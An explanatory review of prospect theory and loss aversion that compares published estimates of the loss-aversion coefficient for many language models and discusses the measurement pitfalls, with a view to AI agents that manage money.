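# Loss aversion in language-model agents: whether it appears in their risky choices, and whether it matters when they manage money

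## Prospect theory and how loss aversion is measured

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, many people turn down a coin flip that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails, even though it is worth $5 on average. The usual explanation is that the chance of losing $100 bothers them more than the chance of winning $110 attracts them. Loss aversion is a central part of prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed in *Prospect Theory* (1979). Economists have since applied it to share prices, working hours and trade policy.

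Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human loss aversion. This matters in practice because people now use these models for critical decisions, and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists finance among the fields where they do. An LLM agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps, such as placing orders or making payments, and some already trade for customers. An agent that weighed losses too heavily might refuse risks that its owner would want it to take. But an agent can refuse a good bet for several reasons, most of which are not loss aversion, so it helps to define the term precisely before asking whether a model has it.

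### The value function and the weighting function

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, instead averages how useful the person's total wealth would be to them after each outcome. Under this theory, someone who ends up with $100,000 should value it the same whether they gained or lost money to get there.

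Kahneman and Tversky found that people's choices can change only because the same final outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, which is called a framing effect. They asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month, and to choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. The sure 500 was chosen by 84 per cent. A separate group of 68 imagined that they had received 2,000, and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69 per cent gambled. Both groups had the same choice in terms of final wealth, between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000.

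Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people attach value to changes from a reference point, the level from which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. This is usually what the person has now, but it can also be what they expected to have. For example, an unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, and an entrepreneur who gets through a slump better than the competition may see a small loss as a gain. Someone who is 2,000 down on a venture and hasn't got used to it may still count from where they started, and so see a sure gain of 1,000 as a loss of 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky expected such a person to take more risk.

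The formulas that most later work relies on come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Writing x for the change from the reference point, the value of an outcome is

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set how much the curve bends. When they are below 1, each further dollar of gain or loss counts for less, a property called diminishing sensitivity. The multiplier λ, called the loss aversion coefficient, is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A λ above 1 means loss aversion, a λ of 1 means the two weigh the same, and a λ below 1 means gains weigh more.

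People also treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, which is probability weighting. The 1992 formula for it is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with one exponent for gains (γ) and another for losses (δ). A bet with one possible gain and one possible loss is then worth w(p) times the value of the gain, plus w(1 − p) times the value of the loss, each with its own exponent. For gambles with more outcomes the 1992 theory applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than to each probability separately.

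To estimate the theory's parameters, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions and had each choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With γ at 0.61, a 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent, an even chance about 42 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance about 91 per cent. Because it gives small probabilities too much weight, the theory can account for people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

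### Loss aversion, diminishing sensitivity and risk aversion over wealth

Loss aversion is represented by λ alone. On a graph it is the kink at the reference point, where the line becomes steeper on the loss side. Diminishing sensitivity is the gentle bend further out, on both sides. Researchers often conflate the two, and the Israeli-pound problems show why they shouldn't. With an exponent of 0.88, half of a sum has about 54 per cent of the value of the whole sum, so a sure gain of 500 beats an even chance of gaining 1,000, and a sure loss of 500 is worse than an even chance of losing 1,000. In the second problem λ multiplies both options, so it cancels out. The majority preferences in both problems would be the same at λ = 1 or λ = 5. A framing effect of this kind is therefore not evidence of loss aversion. To measure λ, researchers need mixed gambles, in which the same bet can win or lose.

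In the 1992 experiment, students stated the gain they would require to accept an even chance of winning it or losing a set amount. The median was roughly twice the loss each time: $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100, and $280 for $150.

Tversky and Kahneman made a neater comparison with two problems that differ only by a shift of $70. In the first, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. The second gamble's loss was $30 larger, and the students wanted its gain to be $62 larger to make up for that. The other problem added $70 to the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything. The second gamble's worse outcome was still $30 lower, but the students now wanted only $29 more on its better outcome. This drop of about half is what one would expect if the value function has a kink at zero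 and is nearly straight above it. A mere dislike of spread-out payoffs should have produced little change.

Risk aversion is a broader term than loss aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, for whatever reason. In expected utility theory, the only possible reason is that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. This plausibly explains why people insure their houses, but Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, showed that it can't plausibly explain why they refuse small bets.

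Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 because each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. The $11 she could gain is then worth no more to her than the $10 she could lose, so the gained dollars are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the lost ones. The eleventh dollar gained is the least valuable of these and the tenth dollar lost is the most valuable, so the eleventh is worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth. If she would also refuse the bet when $21 richer, the same step shows that the thirty-second dollar gained is worth at most about 5/6 as much as that tenth dollar lost. If she keeps refusing as she gets richer, the 220th dollar is worth at most 3/20 as much and the 880th at most 1/2,000, which is a faster decline than anyone experiences. By the same reasoning, an expected-utility maximiser who refuses an even chance of losing $100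 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

The argument still holds if the person refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth. If she refuses to risk $100 to win $105 only while her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must still refuse to risk $4,000 to win $635,670.

Loss aversion avoids this problem because the kink in the value function moves with the person's reference point. Each small bet has outcomes on both sides of that point, so she can refuse it at any level of wealth without this implying that she places very little value on large sums. Loss aversion also fits a case that Rabin takes from the economist Paul Samuelson, whose colleague refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. A hundred of those bets together have an expected value of $5,000 and a 1-in-2,300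 chance of losing any money, and Rabin thinks it would be absurd to refuse them. A loss-averse person can refuse the single bet and accept the hundred if she considers them as a package. If she judges each bet alone (narrow evaluation), she may refuse them all.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports Cox and Sadiraj's reply that Rabin's problem applies to expected utility of wealth but not to expected utility of income. This seems right, but utility of income starts from zero at each new choice, so adopting it means accepting most of the point about reference points. The wealth explanation is even weaker for language models. A model answering a question about a $6 coin flip has no meaningful lifetime wealth, so if it refuses a favourable flip, loss aversion or one of the confounds below must explain the refusal.

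### Measuring λ with coin flips

The simplest measurement holds the gain fixed and raises the loss until the answer changes. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, did this with two language models. Each bet was a fair coin flip with a $6 gain, the losses went up from $2 in steps of a dollar, and the model had to accept or reject each bet, with rejection leaving it at zero. Suppose that it accepts the bet with a $4 loss and refuses the one with a $5 loss. Its limit lies somewhere between the two. At a limit of $5 the gain would be 6/5 of the loss, at $4 it would be 6/4, and the estimate is the average:

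λ = (6/5 + 6/4)/2 = 1.35

The other possible switching points give the following values.

| Largest loss accepted | Smallest loss refused | Expected value of the refused bet | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | $3 | +$1.50 | 2.50 |
| $3 | $4 | +$1.00 | 1.75 |
| $4 | $5 | +$0.50 | 1.35 |
| $5 | $6 | $0.00 | 1.10 |
| $6 | $7 | −$0.50 | 0.93 |

An agent that cares only about expected value can fall in the fourth row. It takes every bet up to the $5 loss and is indifferent to the flip at $6 against $6. Because the instructions ruled out a neutral answer, it has to accept or decline that flip, and if it declines, its score is 1.10. When the prompt contained no research on loss aversion, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 1.09. Yechiam and Tarabeih interpret this as a very minor bias, but it could equally be no bias at all, because the losses rise in one-dollar steps, which are too coarse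 to distinguish the two.

Erratic answers are a bigger problem for this method. Suppose an agent decides at random on each of the first six bets, with losses from $2 to $7. Half the time it refuses the first bet, which puts a value of 6/2 = 3 into the average, and over many runs the rule gives a λ of about 1.7. The agent would look as loss-averse as a human, even though it has no preferences. The coefficient alone would not reveal the problem, but plotting the share of acceptances against the size of the loss would, since a random agent accepts the $7 loss as often as the $2 one.

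### Fitting λ to many choices

The coin-flip formula assumes that α and β equal 1 and ignores probability weighting. To estimate all the parameters at once, researchers offer a wider set of lotteries and use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. Wang and colleagues applied this method to seven language models, using lotteries from an earlier experiment on people. Two series of lotteries were meant to estimate curvature and weighting, and a third, which included losses, was meant to estimate λ. The researchers gave each model every question many times and counted how often it chose the safer option, K, over the riskier one, U.

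The fitting then works like this. Pick trial values for λ, for the curvature (one exponent for gains and losses) and for γ. Use them to compute the value of K and of U, and call the difference Δ. Turn the difference into a predicted probability with the logistic rule,

P(K) = e^Δ / (1 + e^Δ)

so that a difference of 0 predicts an even split and a difference of 2 predicts K about 88 per cent of the time. Work out how probable the model's actual answers would be under those predictions, then adjust the trial values and repeat until nothing improves the result. To see how firm the estimates were, Wang and colleagues simulated new answers from the fitted model and estimated the parameters again.

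The seven estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00. A λ of 0.01 would mean that a loss weighs a hundredth as much as a gain of the same size. Two small models had that value, which Wang and colleagues sensibly treat as a sign of irregular choices rather than a real preference. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted parameters still predicted the observed shares to within five percentage points on average, so a small prediction error doesn't guarantee that λ is meaningful.

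The logistic rule above has no separate parameter for noise, meaning how inconsistently a model chooses. A model with noisy choices picks each option close to half the time, and the search can match those shares only by shrinking Δ, which it does by changing the curvature, the weighting or λ. Some of what looks like an attitude to losses may therefore be inconsistency. Many studies add a noise parameter, and it's worth checking whether a given study did.

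Curvature in the value function can also have the same effect on choices as a higher λ. With equal exponents for gains and losses and no probability weighting, an agent accepts a 50–50 bet when the gain is more than λ^(1/α) times the loss. A threshold of 1.82 could therefore reflect a straight value function with λ = 1.82, or α = 0.5 with λ = 1.35. Choices on coin flips are the same in both cases, so α must first be estimated from gambles without losses. This also means λ is generally not the gain-to-loss ratio at which people accept a bet. With the 1992 median estimates, including probability weighting, the formulas require a gain of about $274 to offset a $100 loss, whereas the students had asked for $202.

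If the exponents α and β differ, the estimate of λ depends on the unit of money, as Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. For example, if α is 0.8, β is 0.9 and λ is 2 when the amounts are in dollars, the same choices give a λ of 1.26 when the amounts are in cents. Setting the two exponents equal removes this problem. Researchers also define λ in different ways, so two papers that both report a λ of 2 may not have measured the same thing. Some compare the value of a one-unit loss with that of a one-unit gain, others take the ratio of the value function's slopes right at the reference point, and others require losses to outweigh equal gains at every amount.

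The tendency to take the sure option is the hardest confound to remove from accept-or-reject bets, because refusing always guarantees zero. People show this tendency even when no losses are involved. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200 on average, and 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. When the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, 65 per cent chose the chance of 4,000. Whether people appear loss averse may also depend on which option counts as doing nothing. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, concludes from the human evidence that loss aversion in bets appears mostly when refusing is not the status quo and the stakes are material.

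One remedy is to make both options gambles, as in the 1992 problem with the $62 premium, where a liking for certainty can't explain the result. A language model that tends to decline gambles, or to give the answer that sounds prudent, could score well above 1 on a coin-flip ladder but close to 1 on a problem like that.

### How loss-averse are people?

Studies of language models commonly compare their estimates of loss aversion with a human figure, most often the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992. The evidence for that number is thin, since it is the median estimate among 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who were each paid $25 regardless of their choices. Brown and colleagues note that the 1992 paper gave neither a mean nor any measure of spread. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat payment, saying that in their experience real stakes made little difference,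 but they also called the estimation of such models "problematic" and put more weight on the qualitative pattern. Modellers in finance continued to use the number despite these limitations.

The broadest estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient, λ, comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The mean λ was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In the raw data, reported in their 2021 working paper, nearly 94 per cent of the estimates are above 1, but a tail of high values pulls the mean above the median of 1.69.

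Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.31. They used only published mixed-gamble experiments whose raw data they could obtain, and fitted the same model, with equal curvature for gains and losses, to all of them. This avoids pooling coefficients that different authors defined in different ways. Brown and colleagues point out that it also leaves a much smaller base of 19 estimates from 17 articles, and that these estimates vary a lot.

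The lowest figure comes from Yechiam and Zeif (2025), who reanalysed the data that Brown and colleagues had assembled. According to Yechiam and Tarabeih, λ was only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size, presented in no set order. Unequal amounts and a fixed order might raise the estimate. In a six-step ladder with a $6 gain and losses rising from $2 to $7, the bets get steadily worse, but the first four favour the player. A person who has no firm view and stops about halfway gets a λ of 1.35.

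Some direct evidence supports this. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, summarises experiments by Zeif and Yechiam (2022) in which loss aversion for small amounts appeared with an earlier team's design. In five studies with 2,001 participants, it was absent once gains and losses were symmetrical and came in random order. The experiments covered only small amounts, and people may well feel differently about their savings. Eldad Yechiam also co-wrote the 2025 reanalysis and the coin-flip study on language models, so the low figure comes from one side of an ongoing dispute.

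Whether a model seems more or less loss-averse than people can depend on which human estimate it is compared with. A model with a λ of 1.35 would be much less loss-averse than people if the human figure is 1.96, about the same if it is 1.31, and more loss-averse if it is 1.07. A researcher who thinks that models absorb human biases from their training text would call the second comparison a success and the first a failure, even though the model's data are the same. Wang and colleagues use another human figure, 2.63, from the experiment whose lotteries they borrowed. This is probably better practice, since a fair comparison needs the same bets in the same order, though a single group of people is a narrow benchmark.

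A loss-aversion coefficient of 1, which means weighing losses and gains equally, is arguably a more useful standard for an agent that manages someone else's money than any of the human averages, at least while each bet is small relative to the fund. Rabin's argument implies that a consistent investor should be nearly risk-neutral towards such bets, however loss-averse people are. Most estimates for language models are closer to 1 than to Tversky and Kahneman's human estimate of 2.25.

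## Choices between lotteries with stated odds

The most direct way to estimate a language model's λ is to offer it lotteries with every amount and probability stated. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models questions like those in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. Each prompt described a gamble, such as a 10 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $100, and listed seven sure amounts for the model to accept or reject. To pass a competence test, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers had to switch between accepting and rejecting only once. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed, and both were less loss-averse than the 1992 students. The prompts also stated each gamble's expected value (−$95 in this example), which made a neutral answer easy to find. Ross and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorised the original studies.

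*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gave 20 models pairs of management decisions and scored each model's loss aversion from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.33, with GPT-4o at 0.62 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.06. The score measures how far a model's answer moves between two versions of a question, so it cannot be converted into a λ.

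### Small gambles with nine recent models

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated λ for nine models that had been post-trained, meaning trained further to turn a text predictor into an assistant. They simulated 30 participants with each model, and each participant made 90 choices between a 50–50 gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. In 30 of the choices, the gamble could win one amount or lose another, and the sure amount was £0. The other 60 involved only gains or only losses.

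Only the 30 mixed gambles can reveal loss aversion, because in loss-only gambles a higher λ has the same effect as more consistent choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) likewise notes that a fit to its own loss-only gambles can recover only the product of λ and the consistency parameter.

The estimates of λ ran from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, but the formula fits both models poorly. Llama 4 Maverick took 32 per cent of the gambles worth more than the sure amount and 23 per cent of those worth less, so it barely responded to the stakes. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles worth less than the sure amount. The other seven models had a λ between 1.03 and 1.19.

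The two extreme values of λ also depend on the unit of money, because Marks and Vollberg let the exponents for gains and losses differ. If they had entered the amounts in pence instead of pounds, the same choices would have given Llama 4 Maverick a λ of 2.95. GPT-4o mini's λ would have risen from 0.88, which implies more weight on gains, to 1.05, which implies more weight on losses.

Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. Each accepted at least 94 per cent of the gambles worth more on average than the sure option, and at most 10 per cent of those worth less. When the two options had the same expected value, all the models except GPT-4o mini usually took the sure one. These ties included gambles without any losses, so a preference for certainty, or just a tendency to break ties that way, may explain why most of the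 loss-aversion estimates are slightly above 1.

A second experiment put the choice in a trading app. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 had to decide whether to buy a stock before a news announcement that was equally likely to raise its price by one percentage or lower it by another. In most conditions, they bought almost every time the possible rise was larger than the possible fall, and almost never otherwise. Fitting λ to such regular answers gave 1.106 in several conditions, but this number has little meaning because the percentages came from a fixed list, on which the closest favourable pair was a 10 per cent rise against a 9 per cent fall. If a model buys only when the rise is larger than the fall, its answers are consistent with any required gain-to-loss ratio between 1 and 1.11. Marks and Vollberg therefore decline to interpret these values. Kimi K2.5's answers varied enough to estimate λ in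 only one condition, where it was 1.007.

The same two models also faced the £0.20 to £12 gambles in three formats: one per prompt, one per prompt with the model's earlier answers included, and all in one list. GPT-5 nano's λ was between 1.005 and 1.04, and Kimi K2.5's was between 1.07 and 1.28. All six estimates are statistically distinguishable from 1, but a λ of 1.005 is too close to 1 to matter in practice. The statistical test covers only repeated runs of one model with one set of prompts, so it doesn't measure how the model would respond to different wording.

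### Stated feelings and choices

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each outcome had its own prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of up to £2 at about +38 on average and losses of the same size at about −10. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people had rated gains and losses about equally.

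The ratings hardly depended on the amount. On the curve fitted to Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, a 20p win is rated about 24 and a £12 win, 60 times as large, about 27. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one list, however, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the amount as its rating, with +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. GPT-5 nano's preference for gains disappeared in this format, and Kimi K2.5 now rated losses slightly more strongly. Including the model's earlier ratings in the prompt also made the ratings follow the money more closely, but less so than the list did. The stock-trading version gave much the same results, except that neither model significantly favoured gains or losses once it could compare outcomes.

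If the models chose according to their ratings of each outcome on its own, they would accept very bad gambles. Gemini 3 Flash's fitted ratings are about +38 for winning £1 and −32 for losing £12, which would make an even chance of the two attractive even though it loses £5.50 on average. But the model took fewer than 6 per cent of the gambles that were worth less than the sure option.

One likely reason for the gap is that the two tasks give the model different information. A prompt about a single £5 win contains nothing to compare it with, so the model has to rely on how people usually talk about winning money. A choice shows the amounts side by side, which lets the model calculate. Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that the models have one set of values for feelings and another for decisions, because the ratings also lose most of their bias towards gains when the model can compare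 outcomes. The fixed scale may also contribute to the gap, because a rating already close to 50 has little room to rise with the amount. Marks and Vollberg did not repeat the task with an open-ended scale.

They also tested whether the ratings help predict choices, by replacing the amounts of money in each gamble with values fitted to the model's own ratings of how it would feel about them. This made the predictions worse in most conditions. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 when its earlier ratings were in the prompt, but even then, fitting prospect theory separately to each simulated participant predicted choices better. Asking a model how a loss would feel is therefore a poor way to measure its loss aversion.

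The tenth model was the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained to continue text but had no post-training. It rated a £5 win at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32. This suggests that the bias towards gains does not require post-training. The bias may come from the training text, since positive words are more common than negative ones in many languages.

The base-model result is weak evidence for anything beyond that. It comes from a single model, which the provider withdrew before the main experiment, and from an earlier prompt that did not state the 50 per cent chance. Only 62 per cent of the runs showed the bias. There was no post-trained version of the model to compare it with, so post-training could still strengthen or weaken the effect. The result concerns ratings, and the published estimates of λ cover only the nine post-trained models.

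### Estimates from three series of lotteries

Wang and colleagues found a much wider range of λ, from 0.01 to 4.00 across seven models. They used 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment in Vietnam, divided into three series. The first two series, 28 pairs in total, contain no losses. In the first, option K offers a 30 per cent chance of $40 and otherwise $10, while option U offers a 10 per cent chance of a prize that rises over the series from $68 to $1,700 and otherwise $5. In the second, K offers a 90 per cent chance of $40 and otherwise $30, while U offers a 70 per cent chance of a prize that rises from $54 to $130 and otherwise $5.

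The third series has seven pairs of bets, each with an even chance of winning or losing. In the first pair, K wins $25 or loses $4, and U wins $30 or loses $21. K gets worse and U gets better over the series, and in the last pair K wins $1 or loses $8, while U wins $30 or loses $11. The longer a model keeps choosing K, the higher its λ.

Seven pairs give only a coarse estimate of λ. If an agent has a linear value function, answers consistently, and takes K in the first pair and U in all the others, its λ could be anywhere between 0.29 and 1.53. An agent that maximises expected value would therefore give the same answers as a moderately loss-averse one with a λ of 1.5. Any finer estimate has to come from how often the model's answers vary, and from the formula that turns this variation into a number. Wang and colleagues put each pair to each model 256 times, which makes 8,960 answers per model,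 but repeating the same seven questions doesn't test any values of λ between those the questions already test.

They counted a fit as reliable if the average gap between the predicted and actual shares of K choices was at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. The pseudo-R² measures how much better the fitted formula predicts the answers than a coin toss does. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both conditions, so one of the 0.01 values and an estimate of 1.91 do not count as reliable.

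The rule did not exclude the other 0.01, from Qwen2.5-7B, or the 4.00, from GPT-5 Mini. Both numbers are almost certainly the limits of the range that the fitting program searched. Wang and colleagues call the 0.01s boundary values. When they later changed the prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's λ went from exactly 0.01 to exactly 4.00, and none of their published confidence intervals for λ extends beyond either number. If an estimate is at a limit, a wider search range would have produced a more extreme one, so 4.00 is not a measurement of how loss-averse GPT-5 Mini is. Without the 0.01s, the 4.00 and the failed fits, only three estimates are left: 0.57 for Mistral 7B, 1.21 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

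GPT-5 Mini's very high λ probably reflects a general tendency to pick the safer option, which the formula could express in the third series only through λ. The model's γ of 2.89 means that a 10 per cent chance is weighted as if it were about 0.14 per cent, whereas people usually give small chances too much weight. With these parameters, the formula predicts that GPT-5 Mini would choose K 69 per cent of the time even in the last pair of the first series, which involves no losses and in which U is worth $174.50 on average and K only $19.

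The instructions may have caused this tendency. Wang and colleagues turned reasoning off for the five open models. They let GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but forbade them to calculate expected values, because people in such experiments are supposed to answer quickly and intuitively. A reasoning model under this ban has to choose on some other basis, and taking the safer option is an easy rule. Marks and Vollberg imposed no such ban, and GPT-5 nano, from the same family as GPT-5 Mini, took 99.9 per cent of the favourable gambles, though the models and bets differed too much for a clean comparison. An agent managing money would normally be free to calculate, so an estimate made under the ban is a poor guide to how it would choose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions may artificially limit the models.

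### Probabilities in words

People often describe risks with words like "likely" or "doubtful", so Wang and colleagues also tested whether the estimates changed when such words replaced the stated odds. They first measured what percentage each of 14 expressions corresponded to for each model. The model chose between, for example, a "likely" chance of winning $100 and a stated percentage chance of winning $100. The researchers assigned the word the percentage at which the model picked each option half the time. "Likely" corresponded to 65 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B, 42 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 80 per cent for people.

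The researchers then replaced the percentages in the lotteries with the closest matching expressions, in four rounds that changed different parts of the questions. Mistral 7B's λ was 0.57 with percentages and 0.01, 0.01, 2.26 and 0.27 in the four rounds. Qwen2.5-32B's λ varied less. It was 1.21 with percentages and 1.34, 0.95, 2.01 and 1.82 in the four rounds, though the last two values come from fits that fail the reliability rule.

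The first round changed only lotteries without losses, yet Mistral 7B's λ still fell from 0.57 to the lower limit. The program estimates λ together with curvature and weighting, so a change in how a model answers questions about gains can alter its apparent loss aversion.

Some of the instability may also come from contradictory questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expressions closest to 30 and 70 per cent were "likely" and "almost certain", but a player who can win only one of two prizes cannot be likely to win one and almost certain to win the other. A fairer test would use pairs of expressions that can both be true.

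### Textbook questions

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues put sixteen questions from psychology experiments to twelve older models and collected 100 answers to each. Six questions concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory and correct reasoning about probabilities, and as human-like if it departed from them in the way most people's answers do.

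On the preference questions, newer models gave more human-like answers than older ones. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On the belief questions, newer models' answers were less human-like and more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while its smaller version answered five correctly and its predecessor two.

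The evidence on model size is weaker than the evidence on model generation. Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers to the preference questions than smaller ones of the same generation, but the increase in human-like answers was not significant. The overall trend is also weak evidence about loss aversion, because only one of the six questions was about it, and another, the framing problem with the sure 500, doesn't depend on λ.

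Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes the models' preferences more human. Memorization could also explain the result, because the questions are famous and a larger or newer model has probably learned more of what textbooks say about them. Textbooks give the correct answers to belief questions and explain why most people get them wrong, but preference questions often have no correct answer, so textbooks report what most people chose. A model that recited them would look rational about beliefs and human about preferences, as Bini and colleagues found. Marks and Vollberg avoided much of this problem by generating their gambles at random from a list of amounts, and most of their models stayed close to expected value.

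### The estimates side by side

The table below lists the estimates, including two from experiments on what changes a model's loss aversion: Yechiam and Tarabeih's 1.09 for GPT-4o, and a λ of about 1 for Qwen3 reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026). The effect of λ on choices depends on curvature, so the third column uses each model's fitted parameters to calculate the gain it would need to accept an even chance of losing 5 (pounds or dollars). An agent that cared only about expected value would need just over 5. For the models that Marks and Vollberg tested, the last column gives the share of all choices that prospect theory predicted correctly.

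| Model | λ | Gain needed to risk losing 5 | Source | Quality of fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 5.1 | Marks and Vollberg | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 5.6 | Marks and Vollberg | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 5.6 | Marks and Vollberg | 92% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 5.5 | Marks and Vollberg | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 5.3 | Marks and Vollberg | 94% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 5.2 | Marks and Vollberg | 93% |
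| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 5.5 | Marks and Vollberg | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 2.5 | Marks and Vollberg | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 8.7 | Marks and Vollberg | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 1.7 | Wang and colleagues | Passes their rule |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 6.9 | Wang and colleagues | Passes their rule |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 11.3 | Wang and colleagues | Passes their rule |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | 111 | Wang and colleagues | Passes, but λ at limit |
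| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | Almost 0 | Wang and colleagues | Passes, but λ at limit |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 18.1 | Wang and colleagues | Fails their rule |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | Almost 0 | Wang and colleagues | Fails, and λ at limit |
| GPT-4o | 1.09 | 5.5 | Yechiam and Tarabeih | Coin flips, no curve fitted |
| Qwen3 (4B and 8B) | About 1 | About 5 | *Sparks of Rationality* | Even-chance bets |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a clearly higher λ than Llama 3.1 70B, but the third column shows that both would need a gain of about 5.5 to risk losing 5. All the models that Marks and Vollberg tested, except GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, would accept a gamble with a gain 2 to 13 per cent larger than the loss. The students in 1992 wanted a gain of about twice the loss.

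Gemini 2.5 Flash looks much more human on this measure. Its λ of 1.50 is well below the usual human estimates, but its value function bends so sharply that it would accept the bet only if the gain were more than twice the loss. Some of that bend may come from inconsistent answers, since Wang and colleagues' formula has no separate parameter for noise. The ban on calculating expected values may also explain some of it. No model appears in both of the larger experiments, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the method. Running the same models on both sets of lotteries, with and without the ban, would separate the two.

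The newest model in the table is probably Grok 4.3. Marks and Vollberg tested Grok 4.1 Fast in a first round in January and February 2026, and Grok 4.3 had replaced it by the main round in June. Grok 4.3's λ of 1.08 is typical of the recent models. None of these estimates is for a model released in the second half of 2026.

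## Experiments that move the reference point

A λ above 1 does not show that a model's reference point moves. The lottery experiments offer each gamble from a starting point of zero, so two different agents could produce the same estimate. One cares about its total winnings and especially dislikes ending below zero, while the other measures gains and losses from its current balance. Suppose each agent receives $1,000 and is then offered a coin flip that could cost it $500. The first agent can't end below zero, so it doesn't count any outcome as a loss, but the second would count losing the flip as a $500 loss.

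An experimenter can tell these agents apart by keeping the final outcomes fixed and changing only the starting point. Kahneman and Tversky did this with two problems in Israeli pounds. The final amounts were the same in both, but most people took the sure option after an imagined gift of 1,000 and gambled after one of 2,000, so they must have measured gains and losses from what they had after the gift.

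### A test that depends on λ

The switch in the Israeli-pound problems requires a moving reference point and a curved value function. It doesn't require loss aversion, because the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels out when both options are losses. If the value function were straight, a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 would be equally bad, and the switch would disappear even at a λ of 2.25. A model that shows no framing effect may therefore still be loss-averse. This is a real possibility for language models, because several recent ones have nearly straight value functions.

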